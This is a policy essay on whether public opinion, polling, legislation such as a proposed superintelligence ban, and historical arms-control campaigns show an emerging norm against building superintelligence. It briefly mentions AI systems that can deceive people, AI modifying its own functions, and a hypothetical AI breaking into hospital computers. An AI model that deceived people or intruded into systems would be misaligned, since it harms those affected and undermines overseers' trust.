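Agreement bias could inflate both the 69 percent who endorsed the sentence from the *Statement on Superintelligence* and AIPI's 82 percent. There is a clearer sign of it in the 2025 poll, where 52 percent of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, but their favourite approach was heavily regulated development. Some of them must have supported both. Pollsters could measure the bias by asking half the sample whether companies should be free to build superintelligence and the other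 half whether building it should be prohibited. If most people in each half agreed, neither result would be strong evidence of what the public wants.

Sponsors can also choose questions that are hard to disagree with. The advocacy group Demand Progress, in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), asked adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", giving weapons and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three percent said yes, and a surprising 17 percent said no. AIPI asked voters to agree both that losing control of AI was a serious risk and that Congress should address it, which left no good answer for voters who thought the risk was small but still wanted Congress to look into it.

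A poll can be useful even if its sponsor has an interest in the result. AIPI published every question, along with a result that weakens the case for a ban. It also says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. This makes it less likely that recruiting people through online panels skewed AIPI's results, but it can't show whether the questions were fair, because YouGov used the same wording.

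Voters' answers about rivalry with China depend heavily on how the question is framed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, December 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In a later AIPI poll, 71 percent preferred keeping powerful AI from America's enemies while maintaining the country's strategic advantage to giving developers freedom to innovate. Caution and advantage are both attractive words, and neither poll asked voters to give up one for the other.

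Many respondents may also not know what superintelligence is. In the February 2026 survey, about 24 percent were unsure about prohibiting it, compared with 13 or 14 percent for nearby statements about overriding AI and shutting it down. The statement about prohibition did not define superintelligence. Confusion has probably grown since Trump began to call all AI "super intelligence", because some respondents may now think a pollster is asking about the chatbot on their phone.

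In a 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how accurately they knew what AI could already do. Among those with high scores, 72 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI before it was proven safe, or at all, compared with 49 percent of those with low scores. Opposition therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from misunderstanding, although respondents also scored higher for recognising that AI can already deceive humans.

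Polls conflict on which generation is most worried. AIPI found that the share more concerned than excited rose with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and over. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 or older in the AP-NORC poll. The questions differed, and AP-NORC used a panel recruited by random sampling, whereas AIPI's respondents had volunteered for online surveys. If stigma is spreading from one generation to another, we can't determine the direction from these polls.

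### Worry that has not become a priority

Most voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct do not treat it as a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves only about 2 percent who did both.

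Such people might believe nothing can be done, or might never have thought about extinction until a pollster raised it. Such an opinion can change quickly. Jain compares it to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. In a Fox News (2026) poll in May, nearly 8 in 10 voters did call AI regulation extremely or very urgent, but they didn't have to rank it against prices or health care.

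The best test of whether attitudes are hardening is to ask the same question repeatedly. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The concerned share rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It was still 52 percent in June 2026, so general worry did not rise over those three years, even if a stigma was forming.

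Quinnipiac's polls show more movement. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and by September 2026, 53 percent did. But the figure had hardly changed since March 2026, so the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignations that followed do not seem to have affected it much. People may keep their views about AI in daily life separate from their views about superintelligence, but nobody has asked about superintelligence in the same words for long enough to know.

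### Fear, distrust and blame

Seventy-three percent of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll measured fear, and people can fear a technology without blaming those who build it.

Many people would blame someone other than the builders for harm done with AI. In the same poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. Miller's critic had predicted that people would direct their anger at misuse. Someone who blames a criminal for misusing an AI system may not blame the company that made it, just as most people don't blame kitchen knife makers for stabbings.

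Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier. Distrust is closer to condemnation than fear is, but people also distrust used-car dealers without thinking it is wrong to sell cars. Quinnipiac's figure would be more informative alongside comparable figures for the heads of banks, oil companies and drug companies.

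In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent of adults thought AI companies and developers were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power, and 71 percent thought they were doing it to advance science and medicine. Those figures add up to 149 percent, so at least 49 percent of adults must have believed both, which suggests that many people see the companies as both ambitious and useful.

Seventy-two percent of voters in the February survey preferred a statement that began by holding the builders of AI responsible for harms it causes. That is a view about who should pay for damage. People can hold it without thinking that building AI is shameful, just as they can hold a restaurant responsible for food poisoning without thinking that cooking is shameful.

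Many of the 58 percent who opposed companies building superintelligence may condemn the attempt, but others may simply think it unwise, as a shareholder might oppose a merger. Respondents to the 2025 poll also took the benefits seriously. Sixty-seven percent said that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. People who held a taboo would refuse to weigh the benefits against the risks, so a taboo can't be widespread.

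Moral language is more common when people answer in their own words. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) found a hatred of AI in open answers that did not show up in multiple-choice answers. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), a 27-year-old man from Ohio called OpenAI "traitors to humanity". But he was answering a question about AI in war, and he added that Anthropic "should get a medal". Anthropic is also building some of the most powerful AI in the world, so he was not condemning the attempt to build very capable machines.

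Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah interviewed by AP-NORC, is a clearer case. She wished that Americans could be "more humane" than to say of China, "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Her objection to the excuse of a worse rival was moral. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, thought of the film *Terminator* and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. He sounded worried and resigned, but he didn't accuse anyone. A multiple-choice poll could easily have recorded the same answer for both.

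People can also condemn what they fear. They condemn drunk driving because it is dangerous, and a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong by risking others' lives. The 82 percent who say that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it might feel the same about a company that built it anyway. If so, people could want superintelligence made safe and still attach a strong stigma to building it too soon. We can't tell from the poll, because AIPI asked what companies should do, not what voters would think of one that did otherwise.

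### Questions that would measure stigma

Pollsters could find out whether a stigma is forming by asking about the people pursuing superintelligence as well as about policies. They would first need to define superintelligence and explain that it does not mean today's chatbots.

| Question | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| Is it morally wrong, unwise but not wrong, or acceptable for a company to try to build superintelligence now? | Whether people condemn the attempt or only think it imprudent |
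| Would it still be wrong if independent scientists agreed that it was safe? | Whether the objection depends on danger |
| A company tried to build it, failed and harmed nobody. How much blame does it deserve? | Whether people blame the pursuit or only the damage |
| If your son or daughter took a job there, would you be proud, ashamed or neither? | Whether disgrace spreads to employees |
| Would you accept a slightly smaller pension to avoid owning shares in the company? | Whether people would pay to stay away from it |
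| Out of 100 people in your area, how many think it is wrong to build superintelligence? | Whether people think others share their view |

Each question needs a comparison. Pollsters could tell a random half of the sample that a company is trying to build superintelligence, and tell the other half that it makes ordinary office software with AI. If 40 percent of the first group and 38 percent of the second would be ashamed to have their child work there, the stigma would be attached to AI in general. If the figures were 40 and 10 percent, it would be attached mostly to superintelligence. Asking the same question about a cigarette company and a weapons maker would show whether 40 percent is high.

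Some respondents might hide their feelings. An engineer in San Francisco may not want to tell an interviewer that she looks down on her neighbours' work. Survey researchers handle this by giving one random group a list of four harmless statements and asking only how many are true of them. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I would think less of a friend who worked on superintelligence". If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second's is 2.3, about 30 percent of people hold that view, and no interviewer learns who they are. The method needs large samples because a small difference between averages can easily arise by chance.

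The question about 100 neighbours would test Miller's claim that most people worry about AI without knowing that most others do. If 60 percent thought building superintelligence was wrong but guessed that only 20 percent of their neighbours agreed, many would keep quiet about a majority view. Publishing the real figure might then encourage them to speak. If only 20 percent thought it was wrong and guessed correctly, campaigners would have no hidden majority to reveal.

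## Whether public support can found a norm without political leaders

Majorities of American voters have told pollsters they would back a ban on superintelligence, but very few politicians have proposed one. If public opinion alone could make building superintelligence shameful, the politicians' reluctance would hardly matter. The history of nuclear weapons is a useful guide because Americans once strongly supported a limit on them that their president opposed.

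### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. Ten states voted on freeze proposals that year, and only Arizona rejected one. National polls usually found around 70 percent in favour, though support fell sharply when pollsters asked people to suppose that the Soviet Union could cheat.

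The campaign did not win a freeze. President Ronald Reagan opposed it and claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate it. The House of Representatives passed a weakened resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected a freeze that autumn. New American missiles arrived in Western Europe a few weeks later. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states and 59 percent of the vote against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, so many people must have favoured the freeze and voted for Reagan anyway.

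The campaign did change what politicians said and some of what they did. Members of Reagan's administration had talked about surviving and even winning a nuclear war. In April 1982, as the movement grew, Reagan said that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That June he opened talks on reducing long-range weapons. Congress later capped the number of new MX missiles at 50 and restricted tests of anti-satellite weapons. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, which went further than a freeze would have.

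Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 probably had more to do with that treaty than the campaign did, which had faded by then. Public pressure helped persuade Reagan to negotiate, but he and Gorbachev decided what to agree on. Sanders now cites their negotiations as a model for a deal with China on AI, as Cappelletti reported.

### A taboo that much of the public does not share

Americans also seem less attached to the nuclear taboo than their officials are. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) had a sample of Americans read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with nuclear or conventional weapons, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional weapons had only a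 45 percent chance, just over half preferred the nuclear strike. Most people evidently judged the weapons by whether they would work, which someone who held a taboo would not do.

Sagan and Valentino (2017) made the choice harder in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In their scenario, Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and started a war, and the American invasion had stalled. The president could march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

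| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred it to the march |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 67% |

The gap of about 11 points between the two attacks that killed 100,000 people roughly measures respondents' aversion to the nuclear weapon itself. Nearly 60 percent said they would approve of the nuclear strike if the president had already ordered it, whichever death toll they had read.

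The survey respondents had not heard the opposing arguments. In a real crisis they would hear from generals, allied governments and clergy, many of whom would object. The experiments still show that a norm can hold for decades even if much of the public would abandon it under pressure, as long as officials keep to it.

In the 1950s, public revulsion at nuclear weapons helped to restrain Eisenhower and Dulles, even though they did not share the taboo against using them. Revulsion threatened their supply of allies, foreign bases and votes, all of which they needed. A private company doesn't need votes to train a model, so disapproval can stop it only through people who control something it does need, such as legal permission, land, electricity, staff or money. Governments control the most of these, so it matters how many people in government have taken up the cause.

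### The Statement on Superintelligence

The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. This gives public opinion an unusual role, because scientific consensus alone would not be enough to lift the prohibition. But the Statement names no government to impose it and no penalty for violations.

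The signatories were varied. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the businessman Richard Branson, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Beatrice Fihn, who also signed, had led the campaign for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Another signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, was one of Trump's earliest supporters (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*).

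The signatories meant different things by signing. Moore called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", which is the language of stigma. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Most of the signatories who had held high office had since left it, so they could make the cause more respectable but could not pass laws. Mike Mullen was a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Susan Rice had been Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mary Robinson had been president of Ireland.

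The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told the Associated Press that he had written to the heads of the major American developers but had not expected them to sign. He sympathised with them because he thought they were trapped in a race. He said it was important to stigmatise that race to the point where the US government would step in, so he was still relying on the government to act.

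### The Sanders–Casar bill

In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. A draft of the bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement as one of its reasons. On 3 September Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

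Sanders and Casar seem to have narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill on 23 September. They first wrote about systems that "match or exceed" people, but the text they introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That would explain why reporters that day left out "match". The ban also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, even if people are still better at most things.

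The ban would be permanent, whereas the Statement's signatories would lift theirs under certain conditions. The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length would depend partly on how quickly a president filled the jobs. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

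Casar said the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", Roll Call reported. These include the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some existing models can already deceive people, so this part of the ban could cover systems far less capable than superintelligence.

Besides prison terms for individuals, the bill includes a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Sanders and Casar compared these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If people came to associate the two offences, the law could create some of the stigma it would otherwise need. Sanders's office also accused companies of breaking their word, noting that Meta and OpenAI had promised to halt development if they could not make a system safe.

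Cappelletti reported that some AI company employees supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and objected that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Another supporter, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thought the current path would probably end in an existential catastrophe and supported a ban "for the foreseeable future".

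Other potential allies were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, asked for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom, the governors of Maryland and California and possible presidential candidates, proposed measures to regulate AI. Sanders wanted people like them to go further, and said that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

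### What happened in the midterms

One prominent Senate candidate, the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, did want to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). In June he had called for partial public ownership of AI companies and warned of "human demise", while his rivals in the Democratic primary proposed guardrails, as reported in *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* (Gibbons, 2026). He won the primary, and won the seat on 3 November.

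El-Sayed's victory shows that a candidate can support a ban and win a closely contested state, but not that supporting one won him votes. Democrats did well almost everywhere, taking both houses of Congress, and El-Sayed tied AI to jobs and the cost of living. Other candidates whom Curi associated with AI safety had campaigned for or written laws on transparency and data centres, not a ban.

Observers disagreed about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought anger over data centres had helped Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubted that AI had decided many votes outside some local contests. Both accounts could be right if AI mostly reinforced what people already disliked about Trump and his wealthy allies.

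Political advertising gave little sign that calling for restraint was a liability. Curi found that advertisements from Leading the Future, the industry-backed network, largely avoided AI. But so did those from Public First, a rival network that Anthropic supports and that wants stronger safeguards. If calling for restraint clearly won votes, Public First would presumably have advertised it. Both networks probably thought that voters cared more about other issues.

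Industry money achieved little. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In a New York Democratic primary, the network spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Most Republicans whom either network backed also lost, so a bad year for Republicans explains much of the result.

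Democrats are preparing many bills on AI and data centres for January (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Even then, a united party would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and 29 in the House, and a ban on superintelligence has little chance of attracting that many. Hashim also predicted that Congress would pass a law on frontier models early in 2027 and that Trump might sign it (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026). Steinhauser was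 pressing for bills on kill switches and incident reporting.

### Ways around the leaders

Elections replace political leaders rather than bypass them. Of the more direct means voters have, local refusals have gone furthest. Communities in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centres on 3 November, and 40 went against the data centres. Some Ohio towns banned them outright, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

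The voters, however, had reasons other than superintelligence. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise. A Texas community organiser quoted in Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) said rural people resented seeing billions go to data centres while their schools closed. A company could build elsewhere, or it could satisfy many of these objections by building quiet data centres and paying for its own power, and still train superintelligence in them.

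But data centres do seem to have acquired some stigma. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and in Ohio Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator he defeated "the face of data centers". Such nicknames hurt a candidate only if voters think badly of data centres. No candidate seems to have won a race by linking an opponent to superintelligence in this way.

Ordinary people can also act through juries when politicians don't. The journalist Casey Newton, in a column summarised by Newsroom America, points out that Congress never seriously regulated social media, leaving that mainly to judges and juries. Besides compensating a victim, a jury can express condemnation by ordering a company to pay punitive damages. But no jury has yet condemned a company for trying to build superintelligence, and someone usually has to be hurt before a jury can act. A jury could punish a company whose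 AI broke into a hospital's computers, but nobody can sue over injuries from a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

Juries can also excuse protesters. In 1996 a jury in Liverpool acquitted four women over the damage that some of them had done with hammers to a fighter jet bound for Indonesia. The verdict embarrassed the British government, which kept allowing the sales. A similar verdict for people who blockaded an AI laboratory would be good evidence of local opinion but would not close the laboratory.

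Skilled people could stop a company without help from voters or courts if enough of them refused to work there. Some staff have resigned, and others have signed appeals or endorsed the bill, but the laboratories still find the researchers they need. A few hundred willing specialists can keep a project going whatever millions of other people think, so general public support is least useful for limiting recruitment.

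### Regulation now, and perhaps a ban later

Politicians who have taken up the cause mostly want to regulate advanced AI, and few want to forbid superintelligence.

| Politician | Position | What they have asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Members of Congress | Permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI |
| Abdul El-Sayed | Senator-elect | Ban, a new agency and partial public ownership |
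| Ro Khanna | Member of Congress | Inspections and safety standards agreed with China |
| Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom | State governors | Regulation and independent oversight |
| Andy Burnham | British prime minister | International agreement to keep humans in control |
| Des Browne | Former British defence secretary | Ban in Britain, then worldwide |

Britain shows the same division. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a ControlAI campaign for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but the campaign did not ask for a ban. Browne, who signed the Statement and does want a ban, wrote in his RUSI article that he was retiring from the House of Lords. He complained that the UK AI Security Institute can test a company's models only if the company agrees.

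This could mean that people in office will not support a ban. Most politicians have evidently concluded from polls that safety rules satisfy voters. They may be right, since AIPI found that voters preferred guardrails to a ban by three to one. Politicians could also point to the rules if anyone demanded more.

Supporters of a ban can reply that norms often begin with the support of only a minority of officeholders. In 1791 the House of Commons rejected William Wilberforce's bill to abolish the British slave trade by 163 votes to 88. The next year hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom could not vote, signed petitions for abolition. The Commons then agreed to end the trade gradually, but the Lords stalled. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, after the prime minister, Lord Grenville, introduced the bill himself. The campaigners had kept abolition on the political agenda, but they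 needed a leader with a majority to pass it into law.

Most causes with a few supporters in office never get that far, even popular ones. In the 1930s Louis Ludlow, a congressman from Indiana, proposed that the United States hold a national vote before going to war, unless it was attacked first. Around seven in ten Americans told Gallup they agreed. President Franklin Roosevelt opposed the idea, and in January 1938 the House voted 209 to 188 against taking it up. The proposal soon looked naive because of the war, and it disappeared.

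Sanders and Casar's bill has less support in Congress than either of those had when they first came to a vote, but it is only a few months old. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so they will have to reintroduce it. The number of members who then cosponsor it, and whether any are Republicans, will be a better measure of support among political leaders than another petition. If a Democratic presidential candidate adopted the ban in 2027, that would be stronger evidence still, because the candidate would have to defend it to voters who might prefer guardrails.

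## Testing the record against indicators of an emerging norm

Sanders and Casar's bill has little support in Congress. Many proposals that later became norms also had little support at first, as did many more that people have since forgotten. Scholars have developed several ways to judge how strong a norm is, mostly for norms that already exist. The same checks can show how far a prohibition on building superintelligence has progressed toward becoming a norm, and how it compares with earlier campaigns at the same age.

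### How scholars measure a norm

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro proposed an influential checklist in 1997 for judging a norm by its specificity, durability and concordance. Specificity is how clearly the rule defines what it forbids. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is more specific than a sign asking drivers to take care. Durability is how long the rule has lasted and how well it has survived violations. Concordance is how widely governments accept it in treaties and diplomatic statements.

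Legro applied the checklist to limits on submarine attacks, the bombing of civilians and poison gas in the Second World War. The strength of each norm was a poor guide to whether armed forces obeyed it, and their own traditions of fighting explained their conduct better. So a high score doesn't guarantee that people will obey a norm when doing so requires a sacrifice.

Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon (2021), in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*, define a norm's strength as the extent of shared expectations about a principle. They keep concordance as a measure and add institutionalisation, which is how far international rules and organisations have adopted the principle. They found that holding the perpetrators of past atrocities legally accountable became a norm in the early 1990s and is now strong, while establishing the truth about what happened became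 a norm later and remains weak. Neither measure depends on how often people comply, so both can be applied to a norm against building superintelligence, which nobody is yet able to do.

It also matters whether people dispute a norm's validity or only how it applies, a distinction Deitelhoff and Zimmermann draw in *Things we lost in the fire*. A restaurant customer who is asked to stop smoking disputes how the rule applies if she replies that the terrace doesn't count as indoors, but disputes its validity if she replies that restaurants have no business banning cigarettes. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch (2017), in *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed*, give the example of the dispute over cheap generic medicines, in which most critics accepted patents in principle but wanted wider exemptions for health emergencies.

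A dispute over how a norm applies can strengthen it, because both sides treat the norm as binding. Challenging whether the norm is valid at all tends to weaken it, unless others are provoked into defending it. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) found that norms stayed robust when challengers contested only their application, provided the dispute did not become permanent.

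Michelle Jurkovich, in *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019), separates norms from moral principles. A norm requires a particular kind of actor to do, or not do, a particular thing. In *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?*, her summary for the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she asks why shaming works so badly against hunger, which everyone finds repugnant. This is partly because people don't agree on who has failed to do what.

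Finnemore and Sikkink's rough threshold for a norm cascade, a third of all states, would now be 65 of the UN's 193 members. But views outside government count too. Simmons and Jo, in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, assess international criminal law partly by what ordinary publics, rebel groups and campaigners say and do. For superintelligence, companies are the most important group to add. Tannenwald also looks for evidence of a taboo in decision-makers' private moral concerns.

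These checks can give conflicting results. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that scholars' assessments vary widely and have often led to competing conclusions. The scores are better kept separate, because a single total would hide those conflicts.

### Landmines and autonomous weapons at the same age

A checklist is useful only if it would have distinguished past campaigns that succeeded from those that stalled. An international campaign to ban landmines began in October 1992. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, began in April 2013. The table scores each campaign about three and a half years after it began. For concordance, "low" means fewer than a tenth of states wanted a ban, and "medium" means between a tenth and a third did.

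| Check | Landmines, May 1996 | Autonomous weapons, October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | High: a familiar object that a person sets off | Low: no agreed definition |
| Durability | Medium: international limits since 1980, often ignored | Low: no rule to test |
| Concordance | Medium: about 40 governments wanted a ban | Low: 14 governments wanted a ban |
| Institutionalisation | Medium: binding limits on use | Low: informal meetings of experts |
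| Main dispute | Mixed: some armies wanted exceptions, others rejected a ban | Mostly validity: whether any new rule was needed |

The checklist does distinguish the campaign against landmines from the one against killer robots. Governments signed the landmine treaty in December 1997, while the campaign against killer robots still has no treaty. Expert support made less difference than campaigners might have hoped. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer 2016) notes that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had already signed an open letter warning of an arms race.

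*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) argues that the campaigners copied the landmine campaign too closely. Autonomy is more abstract than a mine, and autonomous weapons would less clearly break the laws of war. The choice of forum mattered too. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, the landmine campaign left the UN's conventional weapons forum after one failed conference, while opponents of autonomous weapons stayed for two conference cycles over ten years.

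That forum decides by consensus and moves slowly. In 2023 its members gave their experts a mandate that put off any decision until 2026, a delay Stop Killer Robots criticized in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks later said that the experts had met formally for just 30 days in three years.

By August 2026, more than 70 states, over a third of the total, were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). No cascade followed, since agreeing to negotiate is easier than accepting a prohibition, and the United States and Russia resisted binding rules. The Science Diplomat reported that in November governments agreed to start drafting rules but left open whether they would be binding. The campaign is therefore moving again. Its history suggests that support from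 a third of states may be necessary for a cascade but is not enough.

These scores rely on hindsight and would have been less helpful earlier. In December 1993, when the landmine campaign was fourteen months old, the UN General Assembly had just asked states to stop exporting landmines, but hardly any government had called for a total ban. At about the same age, the campaign against autonomous weapons had five governments calling for a ban, but it later stalled. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is also about fourteen months old, so a low count of governments is weak evidence of what will happen to it.

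A norm can form before the thing it forbids is in regular use. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people. Rosert and Sauer recount that the idea of a ban made little progress in the 1970s, when such lasers seemed futuristic and less urgent than napalm. It succeeded once the technology had advanced and campaigners could point to an injury everyone could imagine. Armies also gave up little, because they saw little need for the weapons and could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A ban on superintelligence has neither advantage, because the builders expect enormous benefits and the harm that critics fear has no familiar equivalent.

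Successful norms can also lose support. According to Al-Monitor (2026), some European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of Russian threats. Finland was one of them, and its president helped launch the September 2026 appeal for control of frontier AI.

### How exact a ban would have to be

The draft agreement of November 2025 is the most specific version of a ban on superintelligence. It had to turn the idea of a machine far more capable than people into something inspectors could count.

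Scher and colleagues do this mainly by limiting the computation used in training. They would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, but people could keep using existing models. The ban would rule out repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about four times that many operations. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

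If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, an unmonitored group of sixteen would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which a developer needs approval. Reaching the banned level, which is a hundred times higher, would take about two years. But if ten owners of such groups linked their chips without losing speed, they could reach it in about ten weeks, so inspectors would still have to search for hidden chips.

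The thresholds would also go out of date, because a training run of the same size produces a more capable model as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues would therefore let governments change the thresholds, and would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would check compliance with the research ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The ban is much less exact than the limits on chips and operations, because a method that makes a translation program cheaper to train may do the same for a superintelligence.

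The draft could be specific enough for a treaty but too technical to support a stigma, which needs a line that ordinary people recognise. A soldier can recognise a landmine, but nobody can tell by looking at an AI model whether its training took 9 × 10^23 operations or 2 × 10^24. Tannenwald calls the nuclear taboo a "bright line" norm because the first use of any nuclear weapon would violate it. That line was not obvious at first, and smaller nuclear weapons kept threatening to blur it. Campaigners would have to create a similar line for superintelligence, perhaps at the point where AI designs its successors without human involvement.

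Specificity also depends on a shared definition. The Sanders–Casar bill sets a higher limit than the draft does, and federal agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean all AI. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Superintelligence at three dates

Two possible norms need separate scores. One would forbid building superintelligence, as the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands. The other would require people to keep control of advanced AI, which most governments and some companies now say they support. Scoring the two together would make support for a ban look stronger than it is.

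| Check | Ban, mid-2024 | Ban, late 2025 | Ban, December 2026 | Human control, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Low: general appeals for a pause | Medium: a detailed draft treaty | Medium: a bill with different limits | Low: no agreed test of control |
| Durability | Low: no rule yet | Low: only weeks old | Low: companies openly ignore it | Low: few tests so far |
| Concordance | Low: no joint government text | Low: no joint government text | Low: no joint government text | Medium: 21 countries in September |
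| Institutionalisation | Low: companies set their own limits | Low: no change | Low: a bill that has not passed | Low: voluntary global texts |
| Main dispute | Little to dispute | Validity | Validity | Mostly application |

Of the scores for a ban, only specificity rose, and that was because of a draft that no state has adopted. Support outside governments also grew. Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement, and majorities backed a ban in polls that offered no milder alternative. Under Simmons and Jo's broader approach, this support carries some weight, but so do the companies' positions, and none of the companies pursuing superintelligence has accepted a ban. Investors' willingness to fund the pursuit has not fallen either.

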